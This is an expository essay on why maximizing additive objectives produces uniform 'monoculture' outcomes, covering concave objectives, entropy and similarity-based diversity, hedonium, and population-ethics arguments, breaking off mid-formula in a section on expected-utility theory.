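# Why maximizing a simple objective gives uniform outcomes, and formal ways to value variety

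## Objectives, types and the example used throughout

Many problems in ethics, economics, ecology and computer science share one form. Someone has limited resources that could go into many kinds of things, and a rule scores each possible result. The simplest rule adds up the worth of everything produced. Under that rule, the highest-scoring result nearly always contains only the best kind of thing, repeated until the resources run out. Such a result is called a uniform outcome, or a monoculture.

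The philosophical case appears in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft on population ethics, the field that compares outcomes in which different people exist. Suppose a civilisation has a fixed amount of resources for creating lives, and one outcome is better than another whenever it contains more total wellbeing. Then no population it could create is better than one made up only of identical copies of a small number of beings. Forethought calls this the Monoculture Problem and argues that almost every existing theory in the field has this problem.

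Why is the maximum so often uniform, even when nobody who wrote the objective wanted uniformity? How can we write an objective whose maximum has variety worth having?

### Objectives and budgets

An objective is a function that assigns a number to every available option. Maximizing it means choosing the option with the highest number. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe set out the standard formulation, in which a problem consists of a variable to choose, an objective, and constraints that limit the choice. They write problems as minimizations, but minimizing a function is the same as maximizing its negative. The variable might be the trades in a portfolio, a schedule, or the division of a resource. An objective can also describe behaviour that nobody planned. Biologists sometimes model an organism as maximizing its reproductive success, and economists model a person as maximizing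 expected utility. Boyd and Vandenberghe call these models very crude but say they often work very well.

The most important constraint here is a budget. An objective that counts good things has no maximum without one, because one more good thing always raises the score. Under a budget, a unit put to one use is unavailable for others. Operations researchers call this the resource allocation problem, in which a fixed quantity of time, labour, money or energy is divided among several uses to get the best total. In its basic form, the only shared constraint is that the amounts add up to the budget. Vidal, Gribel and Jaillet (2018), in *Separable Convex Optimization with Nested Lower and Upper Constraints*, report more than a hundred articles on this basic form alone.

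The running example is a problem of this kind, with 100 units of a resource that can be spent on making three things, A, B and C. Each unit produces a value of 10 if spent on A, 9 if spent on B and 6 if spent on C.

When outcomes are certain, only the order of the scores affects the choice. Doubling every score, or taking its square root, does not change which option scores highest. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter.

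### Outcomes, allocations and lotteries

A, B and C are types. A type is a kind of thing that somebody can produce or experience, and two instances of the same type count as copies. In Forethought's scheme, a type covers the qualities of an experience but not how good it is, so two instances of the same type may differ in worth. The running example is simpler because every unit of A is worth exactly 10.

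An outcome is everything that results from a choice: which things exist, what each is like, and where and in what order they occur. An allocation records only how much of the stock goes to each type. For example, the allocation (50, 0, 50) puts 50 units into A, none into B and 50 into C. Many outcomes can have the same allocation, since swapping the places of two units doesn't change the amount of any type. Describing an outcome by its allocation therefore loses information, but this does no harm as long as things of the same type don't differ in ways that matter.

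Dividing each amount by the total turns an allocation into shares, which add up to one. The shares for (50, 0, 50) are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, describes ecological communities in the same way, by the relative abundance of each species, and concedes that this is a very crude model. He adds that "abundance" can mean the number of individuals, their total mass, or the area of land they cover. The choice can change the shares a great deal when a community contains both mice and elephants. The running example measures the resource used, so a share of 0.5 for C means that half the stock went into C, however many objects were made.

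A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A lottery over outcomes differs from a mixture within one outcome, and the difference matters for variety. Suppose one option gives the allocation (50, 0, 50) for certain, and another tosses a fair coin that yields (100, 0, 0) on heads and (0, 0, 100) on tails. Both give an expected amount of 50 for A and 50 for C, but the coin always produces an outcome with only one type, so it offers nothing extra to somebody who wants a varied world. If the score is total worth, the certain mixture gets 50 × 10 + 50 × 6 = 800, and the coin gets the average of 1,000 and 600, which is also 800. An objective that adds up worth and then takes the expected value therefore cannot distinguish them.

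### Additive, linear and concave objectives

An objective is additive when its value is the sum of separate contributions from each unit, and each unit contributes the same amount whatever the other units are. Copies of one type make equal contributions in the running example, so the sum collapses into one term for each type:

$$V = 10x_A + 9x_B + 6x_C$$

Here $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ are the amounts of resource given to types A, B and C. The function is linear, so doubling every amount doubles the value, and the hundredth unit of A adds 10, just as the first did.

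Additivity combines two assumptions. The first is that every unit of a type adds the same amount. Dropping only this assumption gives a sum with a separate function for each type, $f_A(x_A) + f_B(x_B) + f_C(x_C)$, in which the hundredth unit of A may add less than the first. Vidal and colleagues study objectives of this form. The second assumption is that the amount a unit of A adds doesn't depend on how much B or C there is. Dropping it allows terms that involve two types at once. In Harry Markowitz's 1952 portfolio model, which Vidal and colleagues include in their review, the expected return is linear in the shares of money placed in each asset, but the variance of the return, which the investor wants to keep low, contains a product of shares for every pair of assets. How much an asset adds to the risk therefore depends on what else the investor holds.

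Diminishing returns have a precise form in the idea of a concave function. A function $f$ is concave if, for any two points $x$ and $y$ and any number $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\theta x + (1-\theta)y) \ \ge\ \theta f(x) + (1-\theta) f(y).$$

With $\theta$ equal to one half, this means that the value at the midpoint is at least the average of the values at the two ends. On a graph, a straight line between two points on the curve never passes above the curve. A linear function meets the condition with equality, so it is concave, but it is the borderline case with no curvature.

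The square root is a convenient example of a curved function. The root of 25 is 5 and the root of 100 is 10, so the first 25 units add as much as the next 75. If we ignore worth for now and score an allocation by adding the square roots of its amounts, the mixture (50, 0, 50) scores about 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14, while (100, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 100) score 10 each. The left side of the inequality above is the score of the certain mixture, 14.14, and the right side is the expected score of the coin toss, 10.

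Diminishing returns can make a mixture of types better than a monoculture only if they apply within each type, or within a region of similar types, and not to the total. Suppose we take the square root of total worth, $\sqrt{10x_A + 9x_B + 6x_C}$, instead of a root for each type. This is also a concave function of the allocation, but it ranks riskless allocations exactly as the plain sum does, because taking the root of every score preserves their order. It changes only the ranking of lotteries. The riskless mixture of A and C now scores 28.28 and the coin toss 28.06, a small advantage that comes from avoiding risk and has nothing to do with variety.

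Some concave functions are also bounded above. The square root grows without limit, but $x/(1+x)$ approaches 1 as $x$ grows and never reaches it. Forethought uses a function that is both concave and bounded above, and in that theory the bound has effects that concavity alone would not.

Ease of calculation is not a strong reason to stay with linear objectives. According to Boyd and Vandenberghe, whether an optimization problem is easy or hard depends on whether it is convex, not on whether it is linear, as people used to believe. Maximizing a concave function under a budget is a convex optimization problem, so it is also easy.

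### Shannon entropy

Claude Shannon introduced his entropy in 1948 for communications engineering. It turns a list of shares into one number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of type $i$, and a type with a share of zero contributes zero. Entropy can be read as the average surprise at the type of a unit drawn at random. The surprise at drawing type $i$ is $\log(1/p_i)$, which is greater for rarer types.

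If all the resources go to one type, its share is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the entropy is 0. The type of a random draw is then certain. If two types get half each, both terms equal $-\tfrac12 \log \tfrac12$. With logarithms to base 2, each term is one half, so the entropy is 1 bit. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.693. Leinster notes that changing the base only multiplies every entropy by a constant, so it never changes which of two allocations has more entropy.

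For a fixed number of types $n$, entropy is highest, at $\log n$, when all the shares are equal. Three equal shares give about 1.58 bits and four give 2. An uneven split gives less. In Leinster's example, four types with shares of a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth give 1.75 bits. Entropy is a concave function of the shares, and it rises steeply from zero. A 90/10 split between two types already has 0.47 bits, nearly half the entropy of an even split, so the first small portion of a new type adds far more entropy than any later portion of the same size.

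The formula applies to any list of numbers that add up to one, so it is easy to confuse the entropy of an outcome's shares with the entropy of the probabilities of different outcomes. The certain mixture of A and C has 1 bit of entropy in its shares and no uncertainty about which outcome will occur. The coin toss has 1 bit of entropy in its probabilities, but each of its two possible outcomes has zero entropy in its shares. An objective with an entropy term is therefore well defined only if its author specifies which list the formula uses.

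Entropy doesn't depend on what the types are. A mix of half A and half B has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a mix of half A and half C. Ecologists have built a family of diversity indices on entropy, and the best-known ones also depend on how common the species are but not on how much the species differ.

### Similarity, distance and the complete example

Similarity fills that gap by assigning a number to each pair of types. In Leinster's examples, the number ranges from 0, for types with nothing in common, to 1, for identical types, and every type has similarity 1 to itself. Somebody has to choose these numbers. For a set of rainforest butterflies, he gives two different species a similarity of 0.5 if they belong to the same genus and 0 otherwise. Using genetic data or body shape might give different values, and the resulting measures of diversity can disagree. He argues that leaving similarity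 out is also a choice, since it amounts to setting the similarity between any two different types to 0.

Distance is larger for less similar types. In the running example it is one minus similarity, which Leinster calls dissimilarity. For a space that already has a distance $d$, he instead sets similarity to $e^{-d}$. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 then correspond to distances of about 0.105 and 2.3, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 under the first rule. Both rules put the pairs in the same order, but the larger distance is about 22 times the smaller under the exponential rule and 9 times under the first. A result that depends on this ratio therefore also depends on the conversion.

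A and B are near-duplicates, and C is unlike both:

| Type | Worth per unit | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The distance between A and B is thus 0.1, and each is 0.9 from C. The budget is 100 units. Maximizing the plain sum of worth allocates all 100 to A.

Leinster uses an example with the same structure, a pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt. The example does not consider whether some species are worth more than others. If he ignores the resemblance between the frogs, the most diverse pond has a third of each species, so two-thirds of the animals are frogs. If he treats the frogs as identical, the most diverse pond is half newts and a quarter each species of frog. With a reasonable measure of similarity, the proportions fall between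 these two cases.

In the running example, C is further from A than B is, but it is also worth less. Moving one unit from A to B loses 1 point of worth and adds a type at distance 0.1 from A. Moving it to C instead loses 4 points and adds a type at distance 0.9. If variety means the number of types present, B adds as much as C and loses less worth. If variety means distance, C adds 0.225 for each point of worth lost, and B adds only 0.1.

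## Why an additive objective repeats its single best type

When the objective is the plain sum of worth, moving a unit from B or C to A always raises the total, and the gain doesn't depend on how much of each type already exists. We can therefore improve any allocation that contains B or C, so the best allocation is (100, 0, 0).

### The proof

The argument works for any number of types. Let $a_i$ be the worth per unit of type $i$, let $p_i$ be its share of the stock, and let $k$ be the type with the highest worth. An all-$k$ outcome yields $a_k$ per unit of resource, and any other division yields the sum of the $a_i p_i$. Because the shares add up to one, the gap between the two is

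$$a_k - \sum_i a_i p_i = \sum_i (a_k - a_i)\,p_i \ \ge\ 0.$$

Each term on the right is a shortfall in worth times a share, and neither can be negative. So the gap is never negative, and it is zero only if every type in use is as good as $k$. Mathematicians call an allocation that gives everything to one type a corner, because it lies at a corner of the set of possible allocations.

In the running example, all A gives 1,000 and equal thirds give about 833. Of the 167 points lost, about 33 come from giving a third to B and about 133 from giving a third to C.

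With three types, the amount of C is whatever A and B leave over, so the total is $600 + 4x_A + 3x_B$, and the possible allocations fill a triangle. Allocations of equal value lie on parallel lines. If we slide such a line in the direction of rising value, it last touches the triangle at a corner, unless it is parallel to an edge.

Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, gives the same argument for an investor who wants the highest expected return. A portfolio's return is a weighted average of the returns on its securities, so no mixture beats the best single security. The argument requires that shares cannot be negative. If the investor could sell securities short, Markowitz notes, an infinite amount would go into the best one. He rejected the investor's rule both as a description and as advice because it never favours diversification, which he called "both observed and sensible".

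### Ties and near-ties

If B were also worth 10, every division of the stock between A and B would score 1,000, and the lines of equal value would run parallel to an edge of the triangle. A mixture can therefore tie for the best score, but it never beats the best monoculture.

Now suppose B were worth 9.9, about 1 percent less than A. All A scores 1,000, an even split 995 and all B 990. The maximum is still all A, even though an even split lowers the total by only half a percent. If B's worth rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the optimum switches from all A to all B, although the best attainable score rises only from 1,000 to 1,010. The size of the advantage determines how much a different choice would lose, but not how much of the stock the best type receives.

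A thought experiment from Forethought compares two moments, both far more wonderful than anything people have yet experienced. They use the same resources, but one is very slightly better. Under an additive objective, the best world repeats the better moment almost endlessly and never contains the other. Forethought regards that omission as a tremendous loss.

### Types that cost different amounts

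The running example already gives each type's worth per unit of resource. In general, objects of different types may use different amounts. If an object of type $i$ is worth $v_i$ and uses $c_i$ units, then devoting $x_i$ units to that type produces $x_i/c_i$ objects, which add $(v_i/c_i)\,x_i$ to the total. The objective is still linear, with $v_i/c_i$ in place of $a_i$, so the best type is the one with the most value per unit of resource.

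That type need not contain the best objects. If we add a type D whose objects are worth 500 and use 60 units each, one D is worth as much as fifty objects of type A, but it yields only 8.3 per unit of resource. Making one D and spending the other 40 units on A gives 900, while spending everything on A gives 1,000. This is why Forethought describes the life that a civilisation would repeat as the one that "maximises value per unit resource", which may be quite different from the best life.

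Ruzzo (2004) illustrates the rule with a bag that holds 5 units of weight and one box each of three kinds of chocolates: bon-bons (weight 1, worth $12), truffles (weight 2, worth $18) and milk chocolates (weight 3, worth $24). Packing the most valuable box first fills the bag with milk chocolates and truffles, worth $42. Packing in order of value per unit of weight puts in the bon-bons, then the truffles, then two-thirds of the milk chocolates, worth $46. The bag ends up with three kinds only because there is one box of each. With an unlimited supply of bon-bons, the best bag would hold five boxes of them, worth $60.

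### Diminishing returns to the grand total

The belief that each further good thing matters less when the world already contains plenty does not by itself favour variety. Any increasing function of the total ranks riskless allocations in the same order as the total does, as the square root did earlier, however sharply the function flattens. With the bounded function $V/(1+V)$, for example, equal thirds score 0.9988 and all A scores 0.9990, so all A still ranks higher.

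The flattening does matter when the objective includes something besides the total. Suppose we add a bonus for containing all three types in equal amounts. For equal thirds to beat all A, the bonus must exceed 166.7 points if we use the plain sum, but 0.001 is enough if we apply the bounded function first.

### Four conditions, and what happens without them

Besides an additive objective, the example assumes that returns are constant, units do not affect each other, any unit of resource can go to any type, and someone knows what each type is worth.

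The argument assumes constant returns, and diminishing returns can make a mixture optimal. Suppose the budget is 100 units, B yields 9 per unit, and A yields 10 for each of its first 40 units and 8 after that, perhaps because the best sites run out. The optimum is then 40 units of A and 60 of B, worth 940. If instead each type becomes more productive as its scale grows, a mixture does no better than a weighted average of the single-type allocations, so a single type is again optimal, though which one may depend on the size of the budget.

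A cap is a more abrupt limit. If no type may receive more than 40 units, the best plan gives 40 to A, 40 to B and the remaining 20 to C, for a total value of 400 + 360 + 120 = 880. *Problem Set 2* (Diamandis, 2023) includes a general version as an exercise, with a cap of 1 on every variable and a total of $k$. The solution fills the $k$ best types and leaves the rest empty.

The caps produce variety, but the objective still assigns no value to it. Raising A's cap from 40 to 41 moves one unit from C to A and lifts the total to 884, and removing all the caps restores the monoculture, with a total of 1,000 points. A planner who valued variety would keep some of it without the caps. The caps also don't depend on how similar the types are, so B gets twice as much as C even though B is a near-duplicate of A.

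An additive objective assumes that units do not interact. Suppose instead that A and C work better together, as bread and butter do, and every pairing of a unit of A with a unit of C adds 0.1 points. The best allocation is then (70, 0, 30). It scores 700 + 180 from the units and 210 from the 2,100 pairings, a total of 1,090. The mixture scores higher because it produces more of what the objective already counts. Forethought considers a sceptic who explains the preference for varied worlds in the same way, since variety helps people explore and learn. It replies that the varied world still seems better after we allow for such benefits.

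This uniformity depends on resources being interchangeable. If 20 of the 100 units can produce only C, the optimum is (80, 0, 20), worth 920. The best type may also differ from place to place, as crops do with soil, so that each place has only one type but the whole has several. Indivisible objects can also lead to a mix. If an object of type D were worth 720 and still used 60 units, D would yield 12 per unit and beat A, but only one would fit into the budget, and the other 40 units would go to A. This effect fades as the budget grows. With 6,000 units, the optimum is a hundred copies of D.

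Uncertainty about values does not produce a mixture unless the objective also penalizes risk. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether all units of A are worth 0 or 20 each. Choosing only A still gives the highest expected total, 1,000. If we instead maximize the expected square root of the total, the best plan puts about 18 units into A and 82 into B, whose worth is certain. A concave function of the total, such as the square root, changes the best plan here only because the total is uncertain.

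Markowitz replaced the rule he rejected with a model of return and variance, and found that it favours diversified portfolios in a wide range of cases, though not always, since one security might have both a much higher yield and a lower variance than the rest. A portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly at the same time. Similarity between securities therefore matters in this model only because it creates shared risk.

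This hedge lasts only as long as the uncertainty. The best plan becomes all A if the planner learns that A is worth 20, and all B if A is worth 0. The same holds for someone who spreads resources over several candidates because they are unsure what is valuable. Forethought accepts that such hedging is sometimes right but denies that it fully explains why a varied world seems better.

### Costly intensity and the potatium argument

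Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, argues that hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resource, would consist of mediocre experiences rather than extremely intense bliss. The resources needed to create an experience are convex in its intensity, which means that each further step in intensity takes more resources than the one before. Robots that spread through space to maximize total welfare would therefore create mediocre experiences and not fully develop each planet. The title presumably refers to the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a vast population whose lives consist of listening to Muzak and eating potatoes.

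A small model shows the mechanism. Let an experience of intensity $u$ cost $1 + u^2$, where the 1 is the fixed cost of having anyone there to feel it, and let the budget be 100:

| Intensity | Cost of each | Number | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 7 | 50 | 2 | 14 |

The best plan creates fifty mild experiences, and the most intense plan in the table comes last. If the fixed cost were 9 instead of 1, the best intensity would be 3.

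Trammell notes, however, that if the time horizon is finite, spreading further through space has diminishing returns, so the robots would generally develop each planet more fully. In the model, this resembles a shortage of places. If there were room for only ten experiences, the best plan would give each an intensity of 3.

Convex costs therefore change which experience the optimum repeats, but they do not make the optimum varied. They even favour uniformity in one respect, because making all the intensities equal gives the same total at a lower cost. Two experiences with intensities of 0 and 2 cost 6 together, while two with an intensity of 1 cost 4. Costs would favour variety only if each experience cost more as the number of the same type rose. Parfit's population, which Forethought calls "very non-diverse", illustrates this uniformity.

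### How large the repeated unit is

The proof works for units of any size, as long as each unit's contribution is independent of the others. The natural unit is therefore the smallest thing whose value does not depend on what lies outside it, which may be very large.

Suppose that, in the version where A and C work better together, the budget is 1,000 units and pairings count only within groups of 100. The best group contains 70 units of A and 30 of C and scores 1,090. Because groups do not affect one another, their scores add up, and the proof for units also applies to groups. The optimum is therefore ten identical groups, worth 10,900 in total. It has two types and an entropy of 0.88 bits when classified by unit, but one type and an entropy of zero when classified by group.

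The same holds for lives and communities. Forethought lists whole lives and single experiences among the possible basic units, and the choice affects what gets repeated. If value adds up across experiences, the best world may repeat one moment. If it adds up across lives, and a life goes better with varied experiences, the best world may repeat one varied life. If the value of a life depends on the people around it, the repeated unit may be a whole community, with its own languages and professions, copied exactly elsewhere without its members noticing.

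Whether the result implies repetition therefore depends on how many units the resources can make. If everything in the stock affects the value of everything else, a single unit uses up the entire stock and cannot be repeated. The optimum is then the best arrangement of the whole, and additivity across units implies nothing about how varied that arrangement is.

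## Hedonium and the claim that the best future is uniform

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considered how a hedonistic utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total pleasure minus total pain, should value a future in which civilisation spreads through the galaxy. The Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses, and efficient computers could emulate animal nervous systems with much less energy. Engineers might also streamline conscious programs until they had just the features that yield the most pleasure from given hardware. Shulman called computing hardware optimized for pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", which is what a pleasure-maximizing civilisation would repeat, and the equivalent for pain "dolorium".

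If a civilisation spent even a modest part of its resources on hedonium or dolorium, all human and animal life on Earth would contribute a negligible share of the total pleasure and pain. The galaxy's net pleasure would be roughly the expected amount of hedonium times its pleasure per joule, minus the expected amount of dolorium times its pain per joule. Shulman expected the two rates to be equal, so the total would be positive if the future held moderately more hedonium than dolorium. The essay estimates this total but does not describe an ideal world. If pleasure per joule is all that counts, the ideal is a corner solution in which every joule goes to hedonium.

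EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits Shulman with the term but takes its definition from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where hedonium is the arrangement of the universe's resources that is optimized for producing pleasurable experience. Shulman defined it as a material, but the two definitions coincide if the universe's pleasure is the sum of what its parts produce, because the best arrangement is then the most efficient material, repeated. The glossary entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, makes uniformity part of the definition by describing a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness in constant bliss. Shulman's version need not have limited consciousness, since it would have to include reflection and memory if pleasure required them.

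Some writers use "utilitronium" as a synonym for hedonium, but according to the EA Forum it can also mean whatever state a theory treats as the ultimate bearer of value, such as satisfied preferences. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) explains why the difference could become important. Today the main theories of wellbeing have similar practical implications, because money, education and health help people on all of them. But a civilisation that designs minds could create beings in permanent bliss who have no knowledge or friends. Someone who thinks knowledge and friendship are good in themselves might regard a universe of such beings as an almost total loss, while a hedonist might regard a universe of rich, striving lives as a tremendous waste. If their objectives are additive, both would still want one thing repeated, and they would disagree only about which.

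### Why copyable minds matter

The corner solution assumes constant returns, interchangeable resources and knowledge of what each type is worth. Human lives don't fit these assumptions well, since nobody can copy a person or say which life is best. Forethought also points out that institutions that tried to enforce uniformity have tended to reduce welfare, so no society has yet faced a simple choice between variety and welfare.

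Digital minds, meaning conscious computer programs, would change this if they are possible. A civilisation could search for designs of minds that are unusually efficient at turning resources into welfare, then run an enormous number of exact copies of the best one. The search would provide the missing knowledge of what each option is worth. Each further copy would use about as many resources as the last, and the same hardware could run any of the programs, so resources would be close to interchangeable.

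A uniform future could arise without anyone planning it. Forethought imagines many future beings who each reasonably try to make their own life as good as possible, converge on the same best life, and so produce a monoculture. If they all value variety, it would be a public good, and they might prefer to coordinate so that different groups live very differently. Competition might also prevent a hedonium future. A commenter on Shulman's essay argued that evolution among spacefaring cultures would favour those that reproduce over those that spend their resources on bliss. This argument is about which future is likely, not which is best.

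### Variety and Homogeneity

In the Forethought draft, the philosopher William MacAskill compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of individuals all lead very good lives, and they differ greatly in their bodies, personalities, interests and accomplishments. Hardly anyone has a near-duplicate, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of individuals, but each is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety, with the same life history. MacAskill expects most people to feel that Variety is better.

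Two widely accepted principles imply the opposite. Under the Pareto principle, a world is better than another with the same individuals if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. Under anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each welfare level.

Suppose Variety contains just three lives, with welfare 10, 9 and 8. Let Variety\* contain the same three lives, all with welfare 10. By Pareto, Variety\* is better than Variety. Homogeneity also has three lives at 10, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as Variety\*. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

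Variety\* need not be possible to build, because the argument uses it only as a point of comparison, and a complete theory of value should be able to rank it. The three lives must also keep their character as their welfare rises, so that all the variety disappears in the second step and none in the first. This form of Anonymity is stronger than the rule that it doesn't matter who has which welfare level, because it also implies that it doesn't matter what the lives are like. Someone who values variety can accept that Variety\* is better than Variety but deny that Homogeneity is as good as Variety\*.

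The proof never adds up welfare, so it also applies to theories that are not additive. A critical-level view counts only the welfare above some fixed level, here 5, and subtracts any shortfall below it:

| View | What it measures | Variety (10, 9, 8) | Homogeneity (10, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Sum of welfare | 27 | 30 |
| Average | Mean welfare | 9 | 10 |
| Critical-level | Sum of welfare above 5 | 12 | 15 |
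| Egalitarian | Gap between best and worst off, where less is better | 2 | 0 |

The average view is not additive, because how much one more life changes the average depends on the other lives. As Forethought observes, a world of copies is perfectly equal, so egalitarians cannot object to it as unequal.

These views can still disagree about which life to copy. Suppose types A and D from the earlier example are lives. A has welfare 10 and uses 1 unit of resource, D has welfare 500 and uses 60, and the budget is 6,000 units. The total view favours 6,000 copies of A, which give 60,000, over a hundred copies of D, which give 50,000. With a critical level of 5, the hundred copies of D win by 49,500 to 30,000. The average view also favours D, but ranks one copy and a hundred equally. Forethought says that all such views recommend the life that maximizes value per unit of resource. That is true of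 the total view, and of the critical-level view if value means welfare above the critical level, but the average view favours the life with the highest welfare, however much resource it uses.

The comparison between Variety and Homogeneity fixes the number of lives but not the resources, and copies of the best-off person might use more resources than the varied population. Anonymity still leads to near-uniformity when resources are limited. If two people have different lives but equal welfare, we can replace the life that uses more resources with a copy of the other. This frees resources and keeps the number of lives at each welfare level the same, so the new population is equally good. Repeating this step leaves only one kind of life at each welfare level. A theory that favoured a mixture of five welfare levels would therefore need at most five kinds of life, however large the population.

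Forethought uses the term "formal welfarism" for the idea that welfare levels contain all the information needed to rank worlds. A formal welfarist theory either prefers Homogeneity or treats the two worlds as incomparable. Someone can reject formal welfarism and still hold that a world's value depends only on facts about the beings in it who have welfare, since what their lives are like is also a fact about them.

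### Is variety good in itself?

The draft's case for variety begins with a wonderful moment that an additive maximizer never creates because another moment is very slightly better. The intuition that such a moment is also worth creating appears in the Principle of Plenitude, versions of which were held by Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz. It is the idea that a perfectly good God would create many kinds of worthwhile life and not only the best kind. But an omnipotent God has unlimited resources, as Forethought remarks about a similar story, so creating a lesser kind of life takes nothing from a better one. The principle therefore supports adding variety when this uses no resources that could go to better lives, but it gives much less guidance on how much welfare to give up for variety.

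Another argument starts with a choice between reliving your best possible experience endlessly and having a wide range of wonderful ones over an extraordinarily long life. Forethought thinks most people would choose the range, even if they could never get bored. The argument then uses a device from the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, who asked which outcome would be best for someone who had to live through every life in it. If that person would want variety among their experiences, they should want variety across the population too.

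A commenter on Forethought's reply to readers objected that we judge a life as a whole, not as a sum of good things, whereas someone choosing between worlds might reasonably just add up the good in each. Whether we can reason from one life to many therefore depends on whether the boundaries between people matter. Utilitarians often say they do not, but they can draw opposite conclusions from this. One is that every moment counts separately, which leads to the total view. The other, which Forethought explores, is that all beings are like parts of one person, so what happens in one life can affect the value of another.

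The draft also appeals to the value of making or doing something for the first time. Michelangelo's *David* seems to be worth more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole more than the thousandth. If replicas of art and achievements have diminishing value, the same might be true of lives. But the first instance may be worth more because it was harder, since the thousandth traveller follows a known route and a copyist does not have to invent the statue. For readers who think only welfare matters, Forethought offers a different explanation, that the original statue was special because it made a new type of experience possible.

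The draft's reply to sceptics is that a varied world still seems better after allowing for the usefulness of variety and for hedging. A commenter on Forethought's reply found this inadequate, since a sense of loss shaped by the usefulness of novelty would feel the same. The commenter proposed choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either. The commenter would choose the more amazing one, just as a film would be as enjoyable on the twentieth viewing if you had forgotten the first nineteen. This test removes one common reason for disliking repetition, but it covers only one experience at a time, while the defender of variety is making a claim about the whole series.

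The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. If the same people exist in both worlds, Pareto ranks Homogeneity higher without needing Anonymity. Forethought answers that the value of variety is a claim about the pattern of the world, and that strict Pareto would also deny any value to nature, art or knowledge beyond their effects on welfare. It adds that someone who chooses a varied life over repeating their best moment also makes some moments worse, and that this is no good objection to their choice. *The Reified Referent* rejects the idea that a pattern perhaps nobody ever experiences can be good in itself, because that idea brings in an imaginary experiencer. Forethought's first answer will not persuade someone who believes that everything good must be good for somebody, but it shows that this belief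 excludes much more than variety.

### Accepting the uniform future

Some people think that Homogeneity is the best possible future. Forethought concedes that its theory probably won't persuade them much. One reader of its reply would rather give up the aversion to monoculture than separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not change how its options rank. Valuing variety violates separability, because whether a new life adds variety depends on which lives already exist.

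The same reader suggested that much of the problem comes from assuming that welfare depends only on a person's internal states. If relationships are part of welfare, and a relationship with your own clone is worth less than one with someone different, then copies of one happy person would not be the best use of resources. Homogeneity as described might even be impossible, since the best-off person in Variety may have friends who are not copies of them. The repeated unit would then be a community. The reader did not find a universe of copies of an improved Earth obviously worse than a more varied one.

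### What a future without variety would lose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, warned in his essay "Value is Fragile" (2009) of a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing again and again. It would spend the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again". According to Forethought, the AI researcher Katja Grace replied that specifying a goal that avoids such an outcome doesn't seem so hard. Even if Grace is right, giving variety slightly the wrong weight could still lose a lot of value, a case Yudkowsky's example doesn't cover because it omits boredom entirely. Forethought argues that avoiding this repetition would not be enough. Under its theory, a future of joyful and diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all of them were recognisably human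 in origin, because alien and artificial forms of life would be missing.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure such losses on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great". The numbers represent choices under risk, so a future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. Their list of errors that could lose almost all of this value includes a future of nearly identical lives, if diversity matters morally.

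To show how one error could do so much damage, they model a future's value as the product of independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. A future with 0.9 on all five factors scores 0.59. If its diversity falls to 0.05, the score drops to 0.033, a loss of 94 percent. If we average the factors instead, the same fall lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.73, a loss of 19 percent. How much value a monoculture loses therefore depends heavily on whether variety multiplies the other goods, as the model assumes, or is added to them.

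If value is linear in resources, a varied future may fall short of being mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources probably produce far more value per unit than almost all others, so a future is mostly great only if most resources go to something very close to the best use. In the running example, an equal split between A, B and C achieves 83 percent of the maximum because the three types are worth similar amounts. If A were worth 1,000 per unit instead of 10, the same split would achieve 34 percent, which is below the threshold for a mostly great future.

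## Whether coherent expected-utility maximizers must favour uniform outcomes

Maximizing expected utility does not by itself lead to uniform outcomes. Expected-utility theory does not require utility to be a sum over the parts of the world, so even a highly capable rational agent need not fill its world with copies of the best thing.

### The theorem and what it leaves open

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions behaves as an expected-utility maximizer. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, also ranks L at least as high as N. Continuity requires that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.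 Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes their ranking.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if some function $u$ on outcomes satisfies

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(o_i) \ \ge\ \sum_i q_i\,u(o_i),$$

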